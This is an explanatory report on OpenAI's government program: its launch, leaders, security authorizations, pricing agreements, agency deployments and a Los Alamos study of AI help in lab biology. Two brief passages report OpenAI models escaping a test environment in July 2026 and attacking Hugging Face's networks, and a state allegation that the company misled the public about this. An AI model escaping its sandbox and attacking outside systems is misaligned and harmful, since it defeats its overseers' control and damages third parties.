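# OpenAI for Government: its launch in June 2025 and how it is organised

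## What did OpenAI launch on 16 June 2025, and who has run it?

OpenAI for Government is the program through which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sells its AI to US federal, state and local governments and supports their use of it. OpenAI (2025) announced the program on 16 June 2025 in a short post on its website. Most of what the program included already existed. The new parts were the name, a single organisation for public-sector work, and a pilot project with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

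The pilot's customer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department created in 2022 as a hub for AI projects across the armed services. OpenAI agreed to build prototypes for the office and called the project the program's first partnership. The full $200 million was large for a pilot, but it equalled only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. The outlet took the launch as a sign that the company expected more contracts.

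OpenAI moved its older government work into the program at the same time. This work consisted of its collaborations with the US national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, along with ChatGPT Gov, which it had released in January. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* described the launch as formalising work already under way.

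### Selling to agencies before the launch

OpenAI's sales of ChatGPT to federal agencies go back to 2024. That year the company hired Felipe Millon, a senior manager in federal sales at Amazon, to work on its government business in Washington. FedScoop's *OpenAI further expands its generative AI work with the federal government*, from late 2024, reports that the US Agency for International Development had become the first federal customer for ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI hosts this version of ChatGPT for organisations itself, provides administrative controls and does not train on customers' data. NASA and the National Gallery of Art had also bought licences. The Internal Revenue Service had bought 150 through a federal contractor for use in the Treasury, but FedScoop could not establish how many had been used.

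These orders were small partly because of how the US government buys software. The company selling it needs a security authorization, and the agency needs a lawful way to pay.

The government authorizes cloud services through FedRAMP, a program that reviews a service's security so that many agencies can rely on one review. Its levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. OpenAI was still seeking the Moderate level in late 2024. ChatGPT Gov let agencies avoid the wait. It is a version of ChatGPT that an agency runs in its own Microsoft Azure cloud, and The Week's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Gov for government use* described it as based on ChatGPT Enterprise. Because the agency controls the cloud, it is also responsible for the cloud's security, which moved much of the compliance work from OpenAI to the agency. Millon told reporters at the January 2025 briefing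 that customers could "manage their own security, privacy and compliance requirements", according to Tech.co's *Rumors Were Right*.

Agencies pay through what procurement staff call a purchasing vehicle, a contract with terms already settled, from which agencies can order without each running its own competition. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told FedScoop in the summer of 2024 that the company was trying to get ChatGPT Enterprise onto several governmentwide contracts of this sort. A later example is OneGov, under which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates one price for software across the government. In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month OneGov agreement with OpenAI, to begin on 1 October.

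### An initiative, a company and a team

OpenAI called the program an "initiative" rather than a formal business unit, as Breaking Defense pointed out. An initiative is not a legal entity and cannot take on a contract. The entity behind the Pentagon pilot is OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which was to do the work largely in the Washington area, according to Quartz. The name "OpenAI for Government" therefore covers both a brand and team inside OpenAI and a separate legal entity that performs at least the Pentagon contract.

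By 2026 OpenAI for Government was larger than the word "initiative" suggests, with a vice president, its own heading on OpenAI's careers pages, and teams for sales, partnerships and technical support. It also made announcements in its own name. In OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), from February, it presented ChatGPT's arrival on the Pentagon's internal AI platform as the next phase of its national security work. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, from September, lists it and GSA as parties to the new purchasing agreement. The same offer went to state, local and tribal governments.

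OpenAI's job postings from 2026 are the best public evidence of how staff divide the work. The most explicit, for a Head of Government Cyber Integration, a senior post with base pay of $401,000 to $445,000, sets out who decides what. Product teams keep control of what to build. Research and safety staff measure what the models can do and reduce the risks. The security department is responsible for OpenAI's own security and for customers' security requirements, while product policy, legal and global affairs staff make the policy and legal judgments. The program "owns government delivery". OpenAI calls the cyber post a "matrix" role, meaning that its holder coordinates people who report to other managers. The holder chairs a regular meeting across departments, tracks who is responsible for each task, and refers decisions that no single department can settle to more senior staff.

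The other job postings describe how a sale proceeds. Some deals come through partners, such as cloud providers and resellers. In OpenAI's *Partnerships Operations Lead, OAI for Government*, the new hire manages these deals from first contact through approvals and contracting, working with account directors, lawyers, finance staff and security reviewers. The commercial team then hands the customer to a group called Technical Success, along with a record of what OpenAI and the partner have promised. According to OpenAI's *Head of Technical Success, Government*, that group's engineers help before the sale, turn prototypes into working systems, and stay on afterwards to increase use. OpenAI judges them by renewals and expansion as well as by results for the agency.

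Some of this was still a plan when OpenAI advertised the jobs. The company wanted someone for the partnerships post who would "create processes that do not yet exist", and it asked the technical head to build an organisation as well as run it. The postings are better evidence of how OpenAI divides authority than of how smoothly work passes between the people who hold it.

They also show that the program had expanded beyond its original scope. In June 2025 OpenAI offered it to governments within the United States. The 2026 cyber posting describes its customers as "U.S. and allied government institutions", and the technical head's responsibilities include the international public sector. OpenAI has another program for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported in December 2025 that George Osborne,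 the former British finance minister, would lead it from London, focusing on data centers and computing power. That suggests a rough split in which OpenAI for Countries helps countries build AI infrastructure and OpenAI for Government sells AI tools to their ministries. But OpenAI's chief operating officer also linked Osborne's program to public services such as health care and education, so the two overlap.

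### Who has led it

OpenAI named no head of the program at launch. Katrina Mulligan, whom Breaking Defense identified as the company's national security lead, spoke for it and called the CDAO project "a major milestone for OpenAI for Government". That same week, FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government* credited her as a key driver of the work and gave her title as head of national security policy and partnerships. Her undated biography on the Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* page says that she leads the program's national security work, and that she had earlier been chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth and, before that, a senior Pentagon official for special operations.

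Mulligan was still in the job on 3 March 2026, when UCLA Law published *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), and no report of a departure appears to have followed. In that interview she described days spent designing guardrails for the use of OpenAI's technology, structuring agreements with the Pentagon and negotiating their terms. Her account of working on both guardrails and agreements fits a little awkwardly with the cyber posting, which assigns policy judgments to departments outside the program.

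A second former Pentagon official, Caroline Zier, now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (26 November 2026). She was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. The outlet did not describe her as Mulligan's successor or as part of the program, and their titles differ.

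Millon has run the commercial side. In a 2026 interview, MeriTalk described him as OpenAI's first government hire and the leader of its government sales.

Joseph Larson heads the program overall. The think tank CSIS lists him as vice president and head of government at OpenAI, while Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* gives his title as "Vice President, OpenAI for Government" and describes his remit as covering local, state, federal and international partners. A remit that broad presumably includes Millon's sales team.

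The date of Larson's arrival is less certain than his role. The Org's *Joseph Larson*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, gives July 2025, the month after the launch. The entry is a weak source because it shows a vice president with no direct reports and no team. However, the date fits the absence of any named head in June, and his other biographies do not contradict it.

From 2022 to 2024 Larson was a deputy head of the CDAO, the office that later gave OpenAI its pilot contract. He was responsible there for "algorithmic warfare", the use of AI in military operations. He also oversaw the creation of Task Force Lima, which studied whether the Pentagon could trust generative AI. According to Breaking Defense, the task force in effect approved the technology in December 2024, with extensive safeguards. Before joining the CDAO, Larson led Project Maven, the Pentagon effort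 to apply AI to intelligence and surveillance, where he had earlier been deputy chief as a Marine Corps reservist. He has also worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with defense and intelligence customers, and twice at Anduril, a maker of autonomous military systems, the second time as senior vice president and chief of staff. He had left the CDAO by the end of 2024, at least five months before it hired OpenAI, and if The Org's date is right, he joined OpenAI only after the award.

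### From the Pentagon to its suppliers

Larson's career is an unusually complete example of the common move from government to industry. By late 2024, OpenAI had hired Sasha Baker, a former acting undersecretary of defense for policy, to lead its national security policy team. Retired General Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, had joined its board in June 2024. Mulligan and Zier also came from the Pentagon. Critics of such moves worry that officials who expect jobs in industry may treat future employers leniently, and that companies that hire former officials gain contacts and inside knowledge that their competitors lack.

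On 21 July 2026, Arkenstone Defense, a Californian company, announced Larson's appointment to its board, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. He kept his job at OpenAI. Arkenstone sells other companies the services they need to become government suppliers, including payroll, personnel security, contracting support and help with accreditation, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director*. A week before announcing Larson's appointment, it had made Jason Rathje, the founding director of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, its executive chairman.

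Larson's two roles could conflict, because he runs OpenAI's government business while helping to govern a company whose customers want to sell to the same agencies. Some of those customers could be OpenAI's rivals or partners. ExecutiveBiz reported no criticism of the appointment and no dealings between the two companies. Larson explained the appointment by saying that too many companies "underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier", and that Arkenstone makes it easier for them to become one. The word "independent" in his board title normally means independent of Arkenstone's management and has no bearing on his position at OpenAI.

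Dan Driscoll's appointment drew more attention. Driscoll was secretary of the Army until September 2026, when he left after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On 2 November OpenAI named him senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, thought the job could raise some conflict-of-interest concerns. Lee also saw a trend of hiring prominent officials "to strengthen their relationship with the government" and the business that comes with it.

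Driscoll's move to OpenAI raises particular concerns. As Army secretary, he had pushed the Army to replace custom-built military software with commercial products, the kind OpenAI sells. He was also still in office in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). None of this shows that he favoured the company, and many officials with no tie to OpenAI wanted the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology. But because he joined OpenAI soon after leaving office, the question of favouritism is harder to dismiss than it is for Larson, who spent time at Anduril in between.

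Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. In OpenAI's press release, he said his purpose was to help the United States and its allies put AI to work responsibly. Mulligan had made a fuller case for such moves in an interview with UCLA Law, months before Driscoll's appointment. She had become convinced that AI companies, not governments, would make the decade's most important national security decisions, and she thought her experience could help. Another argument is that someone who has never worked under the government's security and purchasing rules will struggle to sell under them, and OpenAI's job postings ask for that experience. These arguments explain why a company would want former officials, but they don't address the worry about how officials behave while they are still in office.

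Driscoll's post appears to be outside OpenAI for Government. OpenAI described him as an adviser who works with senior leadership and outside partners, focuses particularly on US allies, and helps the company's teams understand what national security institutions need. It gave him no sales or delivery duties. Constantin reported that OpenAI linked the hire to Daybreak, its cyber resilience program with allies and partners. He is likely to meet OpenAI for Government's staff often, since their remit now also includes allied governments and cyber defense.

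## What does the program offer, and how does each part work?

At the launch, OpenAI offered governments its most capable models in secure environments, custom models for national security, hands-on support, and advance notice of coming products. Nearly all the public evidence is about the models in secure environments, and the least is known about the custom models.

### Two versions of ChatGPT

Employees can do much the same work in either ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI hosts, or ChatGPT Gov, which the agency hosts. The choice mainly affects where the data is stored and who must obtain security approval.

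With ChatGPT Enterprise, an agency's staff sign in to a workspace, and their messages and files go to systems that OpenAI manages. The agency therefore needs good reason to trust OpenAI's security.

*ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, a 2026 OpenAI help page, describes ChatGPT Gov as a "containerized frontend application", meaning a packaged program that supplies the chat window and the administrators' controls. The model runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The agency can choose Azure's commercial cloud or Azure Government, a separate cloud for public bodies. Conversations and uploaded files stay in the cloud environment that the agency controls.

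According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), the new version had "many of the same features" as ChatGPT Enterprise. Staff could save and share conversations, upload text and images, and build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions for a particular task. It used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI did not list the Enterprise features it lacked. By August 2025 ChatGPT Enterprise also had Advanced Voice Mode and Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources. Neither was on ChatGPT Gov's original feature list. Agencies could not use ChatGPT Gov on the day it was announced, but Millon said it would be ready for live testing "within a month", The Week reported.

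ChatGPT Gov could save agencies from waiting for OpenAI's authorization because it ran on Microsoft's government cloud, which had already passed security review. A security review covers everything that handles the data, including the buildings, the network, the software and the staff who can reach the servers. An agency building on a reviewed cloud can rely on that work and has to assess only what it adds, which in this case was the ChatGPT Gov application and the agency's own settings. An agency could therefore work towards FedRAMP High, or towards Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's level for sensitive but unclassified data, while OpenAI was still seeking authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise.

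ChatGPT Gov did not come with either approval, though OpenAI said it believed that self-hosting would speed up agencies' internal decisions.

### OpenAI's own authorization

A company seeking FedRAMP authorization used to need a federal agency to sponsor its review. OpenAI had approached the US Agency for International Development, but the agency mostly closed early in the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

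FedRAMP removed the obstacle in August 2025 by prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a company had to show demand from at least five major agencies or win a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, the program's faster route, within two months. FedRAMP (2025) put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list, with a plan to reach the Low level by early November.

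OpenAI missed that date by about two months. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the service as certified "as of" 9 January 2026 and now places it at the Moderate level. The January date is probably not when the service reached Moderate, because FedScoop reported a Low authorization early in 2026 and OpenAI (2026) did not announce Moderate until 27 April. The April authorization covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the interface programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

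Moderate authorization gives agencies a shared file of security evidence, but each agency still decides for itself whether to accept the service. The value of that evidence is disputed. FedRAMP 20x relies heavily on automated checks and continuing reports from the company. ProPublica reported in 2026 that former employees considered FedRAMP, after staff cuts, little more than a rubber stamp for the industry. A GSA spokesperson replied that it had "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms". The criticism was of FedRAMP as a whole and is not evidence of a fault in OpenAI's service.

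The authorised version also does less than the commercial one. According to OpenAI, the web version supported only ordinary chat in late November 2026, while the desktop version could also carry out longer tasks and write code. Web search used stored copies of pages, so results could be out of date. Specialised models for images, speech and the life sciences were not yet available.

For data that needs FedRAMP High or IL5, OpenAI still depends on other companies' clouds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a separate cloud for government work called GovCloud, and GPT-5.4 arrived there on 3 June 2026, as AWS (2026) announced. Approval of OpenAI's models at High and IL5 followed on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, is available there too. OpenAI now lists the following levels on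 its government page:

| Product | Whose cloud service | FedRAMP Moderate | FedRAMP High | IL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP version | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| API, FedRAMP version | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| API in AWS GovCloud | Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex in AWS GovCloud | Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT Gov is absent from OpenAI's table, presumably because its approval depends on each agency's installation. OpenAI still recommends it for sensitive work.

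Agencies that use OpenAI's models through another company's cloud can wait longer for new ones. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family, made up of Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise had it a day later, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (August 2026). Terra and Luna reached AWS GovCloud on 24 August, more than six weeks after the release, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Sol, the most capable of the three, was not included. All three reached Azure Government on 9 September, almost nine weeks after the release, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

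Nextgov/FCW also raised a safety question about the quick arrival. In July, a group of OpenAI models including Sol had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an industry meeting on 23 July that if companies approached security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", but OpenAI kept its certification.

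FedRAMP certifies a cloud service and how it protects data. The certification largely does not cover whether a model might do something harmful, and GPT-5.6 entered government use under the certification OpenAI already held. OpenAI had shown the models to selected partners in late June, in a trial that included some "engagement with the U.S. government", but Nextgov/FCW did not describe what officials had examined.

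### Custom models, support and advance notice

In one line of the launch post, OpenAI offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". It did not say who could have one, what it would cost or how it would differ from the standard product. A custom model might be an ordinary one with extra training on an agency's documents, or one adjusted to answer requests that the public version refuses. The post also mentioned work at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories but did not describe the models there as custom. OpenAI's current government page promotes its models for national security but does not list custom ones among the ways to buy.

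The closest offering with public terms is Daybreak, OpenAI's line of cybersecurity tools. Since September 2026, every government body whose identity OpenAI has verified has qualified for Daybreak Blue, the version for defenders, at half price. These bodies can also request Daybreak Red, which is for advanced work such as confirming that a weakness can be exploited, but they pay full price for it. Commercial customers can buy Daybreak models too, so they are specialised products rather than custom models for one agency.

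In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (August 2025), OpenAI promised hands-on support for government users, including introductory courses and an online community, with help from the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group. Early in 2026, Millon said that OpenAI was directly training staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), even though HHS had bought through the reseller Carahsoft, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

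Some officials doubted that support would work well under a contract that GSA had negotiated. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, wanted each agency to be able to enforce terms written for its own needs. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official, replied that GSA "does not see itself as a middle-man for day-to-day product support" and that agencies deal directly with the companies. His reply explains who provides support, but it is a weaker answer to Horton's point about enforcement, since a governmentwide contract cannot set out what every agency needs.

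By September 2026, OpenAI had added usage estimates, spending limits and advice on managing costs to the support it offered. Its webinar for government leaders that month covered "how consumption-based pricing works".

OpenAI said at the launch only that customers would get "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan, and it has not described what they see or how early. An earlier version of the help page for the FedRAMP service is one small public example. It gave autumn 2026 as the expected date for signing in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, which would help a technology department decide when to train its staff. Any fuller briefings take place in private.

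### From one dollar to paying by use

On 6 August 2025, OpenAI and GSA set the program's first governmentwide price, offering ChatGPT Enterprise to every federal executive branch agency for $1 per agency for a year. The offer included an additional 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and features. HHS was the first agency to accept. The offer ended on 30 September 2026.

The agreement that replaced it runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. Agencies pay no licence fee (normally $15 per user per month) and half the standard price for usage. There is no minimum order. GSA opened the agreement to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies, and OpenAI extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. Each agency "places and funds its own order".

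For an agency with 1,000 users, the standard licence fee would be $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Over the 27 months, the agency would save $405,000.

The agency still has to pay for usage. OpenAI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a long document costs more than a quick question, and the more capable models usually cost more per token. If the 1,000 employees each used $40 worth a month at standard prices, the yearly bill would be $480,000 before the discount and $240,000 after it, which is more than the $180,000 licence fee the agency avoided. The discounted bill would equal that fee if usage were $30 per person per month at standard prices. An agency coming off the earlier offer was paying only $1 for licences, so the new agreement is a price rise for any such agency that uses ChatGPT regularly.

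The discount may also depend on which cloud an agency uses. OpenAI limits it to "eligible first-party usage", which seems to mean its own services and would exclude models that Amazon or Microsoft runs. But GSA lists "supported cloud marketplaces" among the ways to order. The answer matters for budgeting at agencies with the most sensitive data, because the High and IL5 products in OpenAI's table all run on Amazon's cloud.

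On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced a statewide agreement with California. State and local agencies there pay no monthly fee per user and half price for usage, with no minimum number of users or minimum spending (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). OpenAI had offered the same terms to every state in September.

California had already negotiated half-price access to Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, in the summer. The purchase went ahead even though the state was suing OpenAI. In November, the state's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's test agents had caused the attack on Hugging Face and that the company had misled the public about its testing.

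### Does a near-free offer create dependence?

Critics soon objected to the $1 price. Ask Sage, which helps organisations use AI from various suppliers, filed protests on 15 August 2025 against GSA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It argued that ChatGPT Enterprise lacked FedRAMP authorization, which was true at the time, and that the low price would tie agencies to one supplier. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained of "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome. The protest did not end OpenAI's agreement, which ran until the following September.

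Horton, who had no product to sell, told FedScoop something similar. He said companies wanted agencies to build their systems and ways of working around one product, so that leaving it would take too much time and effort once the price rose.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks habit is the stronger tie. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, from August 2026, she argued that agencies might be technically free to change products but stay because moving is so troublesome. They would therefore have the most bargaining power before their staff came to depend on the tool. Federal purchasing rules warn against very low opening prices for much the same reason. OpenAI's own service offers an example of the trouble of moving. When an agency transfers from the commercial version of ChatGPT Enterprise to the FedRAMP version, OpenAI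 does not copy the files that its staff have uploaded.

GSA replied that the offers were deliberately short. Hale said they let agencies explore the technology at low risk, and that GSA would look at demand, performance and the market before deciding what came next. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, argued that the government has more bargaining power when it buys as one customer than through dozens of separate contracts. OpenAI's spokesperson told FedScoop that the offer had helped agencies understand the tools and "plan for continued use". That fairly describes a trial, but it is also what a company would hope for if it expected the trial to retain customers.

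The September 2026 agreement addresses some of the criticism. Agencies did not suddenly return to full price, and they can leave without breaking a commitment because they have no minimum spend. They also have alternatives, including Claude, which Constantin reports Anthropic sells to US governments at 40 percent off. But OpenAI sets the prices to which the 50 percent discount applies, and the discount ends after 2028. By then, the earliest customers will have used ChatGPT for more than three years, so the negotiations over later prices will be a better test of Tillipman's argument than those in 2026.

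### How many people use it

In January 2025, OpenAI said that more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent more than 18 million messages since the start of 2024, or about 200 each. In September 2026, it said that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT.

The 90,000 figure counts everyone who had used ChatGPT, including people who tried it once and stopped, while the other figure counts everyone with access, some of whom may never have opened it. When a department the size of HHS makes ChatGPT available to all its staff, the number with access jumps on the first day, whether or not they use it. The two figures therefore show that ChatGPT became available to far more public employees, but not that use rose elevenfold.

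OpenAI has not always distinguished between users and people with access. In August 2026 its spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over one million "users" across all levels of government, and a month later OpenAI gave the same number for people with access. Two larger figures from that September are even weaker measures of ChatGPT use. GSA's count of roughly 3.5 million federal employees covers access to AI tools from several companies, and OpenAI's 23 million is the whole public-sector workforce that the new agreement makes eligible. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how many government employees use ChatGPT in a given month, which would show how far use has grown.

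## What were the named agencies doing with OpenAI's tools?

OpenAI's launch post listed five existing collaborations in one sentence, without saying how large any of them was. They varied widely in size. NASA had bought an annual software licence, while Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was working with OpenAI to put a model on a classified supercomputer.

### The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA

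The Air Force Research Laboratory develops military technology, but it planned to use OpenAI's tools for ordinary office work. In late 2024 it was entering a limited partnership with OpenAI for ChatGPT Enterprise, the first of its kind in the Pentagon. Staff were to try the tool for finding internal resources, basic coding and learning about AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the partnership covered only unclassified systems and data, and that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

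By January 2025, OpenAI was describing the laboratory as an active user. Neither appears to have published user numbers or results since.

Even less is known about NASA's use of the tools. It began testing them in 2023 and bought an annual licence for ChatGPT Enterprise in the summer of 2024, but it did not tell FedScoop what its staff were doing with it. That licence would have expired around the time the program launched. It is unclear whether NASA renewed it, and from August 2025 the agency could have taken the $1 offer instead.

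### The Treasury

The Treasury's use of ChatGPT has grown the most visibly. The Internal Revenue Service's 150 licences from 2024 may have gone largely unused, although a person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the Treasury had tested ChatGPT with a small group.

A much bigger order followed three weeks before the launch. According to HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, the Treasury's technology office arranged to buy up to 3,000 ChatGPT licences through a reseller, for up to $3.35 million over two years and four months. By late September 2025 the department had committed only $88,800, less than 3 percent of the maximum. The $1 offer, which began that August, probably explains part of the gap.

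By February 2026 the Treasury was offering ChatGPT Enterprise throughout the department, according to its *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). Employees apply for an account, agree to rules of behaviour and take a course on acceptable use. They may then use ChatGPT to summarise and analyse "all but the highest sensitivity data sets".

Officials identified the privacy risk as someone pasting in restricted information. To guard against this, the system forwards prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to the Treasury's security center. It deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days.

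The assessment gives no number of users. Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, told MeriTalk in 2026 that the Treasury had an active deployment, and he credited wider use there to its senior leaders' familiarity with AI. He gave no figures and had an interest in presenting the deployment as a success. One of the Treasury's stated aims was to make staff familiar with AI and more trusting of it, so a high number of users would not by itself show that they were getting more done.

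### The National Institutes of Health

There appears to be no public description of what OpenAI's collaboration with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, involved. The closest match is another HigherGov (2025) entry, which lists a $252,684 NIH order for one year of ChatGPT Enterprise licences, starting in February 2025. The entry does not give the number of licences and is inconsistent about which part of NIH placed the order.

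NIH was also using OpenAI's models without buying from OpenAI. In January 2025 it began piloting a chatbot called ChIRP, which ran GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud and was open to all NIH staff. It was meant to let scientists work with unpublished results and de-identified clinical data without putting them into a public chatbot. Waxman's *ChIRP* calls the service "homegrown" and mentions no partnership with OpenAI. One of NIH's institutes had a similar tool that also used OpenAI's models through Azure, according to HHS's *NHLBI Chat*.

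In September 2025, HHS, NIH's parent department, told all its employees that they would get ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. That rollout was different from the work described above, and came three months after OpenAI had listed NIH as an established collaborator.

NIH counted 124 uses of AI in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 82 the year before, and a senior technology official said OneGov deals had helped with the increase, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Many of the 124 were still pilots, and the count covers AI from any source, so it is weak evidence of how much NIH used OpenAI's tools.

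### A biology experiment at Los Alamos

OpenAI's work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories went much further. One of its first projects there was a safety study. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would test whether OpenAI's models could help people carry out biological work in a laboratory, because a chatbot might help someone without training make a biological weapon. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave people a mild advantage in gathering the relevant information, but those tests used only written tasks. People mostly learn to grow cells and handle equipment by practice, so a good written answer may not be enough.

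The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio and respond in speech. Volunteers found the audio and video distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing red buttons on machines that had none. The team switched to o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task, a safe stand-in for more dangerous work, was to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria so that they would make proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the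 previous day's.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly everyone completed the first day. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and trigger production of the protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT managed this, as did one of the four remaining people without it.

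With so few people, luck could easily have produced that result. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed whichever group they joined, random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26 percent of the time. The researchers also let people try again, but their totals for the control group's second attempts do not add up.

The experiment had other weaknesses. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT contributed. The researchers also judged the task too easy to separate the groups well, because people without AI could mostly complete it. Some ChatGPT users said its long answers slowed them down.

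Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their results were "consistent with" AI raising people's practical skills, and that measuring the effect would take more participants. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had made the stronger claim that the findings showed ways AI could improve novices' skills. The data support only the more cautious conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a later randomised trial, describes earlier hands-on studies of this kind as rare, very small or short.

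The laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, so this was a research partnership, unlike the licence sales at other agencies.

### The January 2025 agreement and Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, with Microsoft's help. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a classified network.

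The planned uses included treating disease, protecting the power grid, reducing the risk of nuclear war, and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For the nuclear security work, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a use was acceptable, or by what standard.

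Running the model on Venado differed from how OpenAI normally supplies its technology. ChatGPT sends each question over the internet to a model in an outside data center, and even with ChatGPT Gov the model stays in Microsoft's cloud. But a classified network is cut off from the public internet, so scientists working on one can only use a model that runs inside it.

That requires copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, onto the government's machine. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so OpenAI guards them closely. OpenAI also cannot update the model or monitor its use remotely on an isolated network, as it can with its own service. The promised reviews therefore matter more at Los Alamos than at an agency using ordinary ChatGPT.

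The January agreement set out a plan, and in its June launch post OpenAI described the work as under way. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, a successor to o1. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same announcement but mentioned only the "o-series". The planned work included studying how plutonium ages, which matters for keeping old warheads reliable, and developing safeguards against biological threats.

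Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado. Millon made the broader claim to MeriTalk that OpenAI had never before deployed a model outside its own cloud. He was presumably counting Microsoft's cloud as part of OpenAI's, because Azure customers were already using OpenAI's models.

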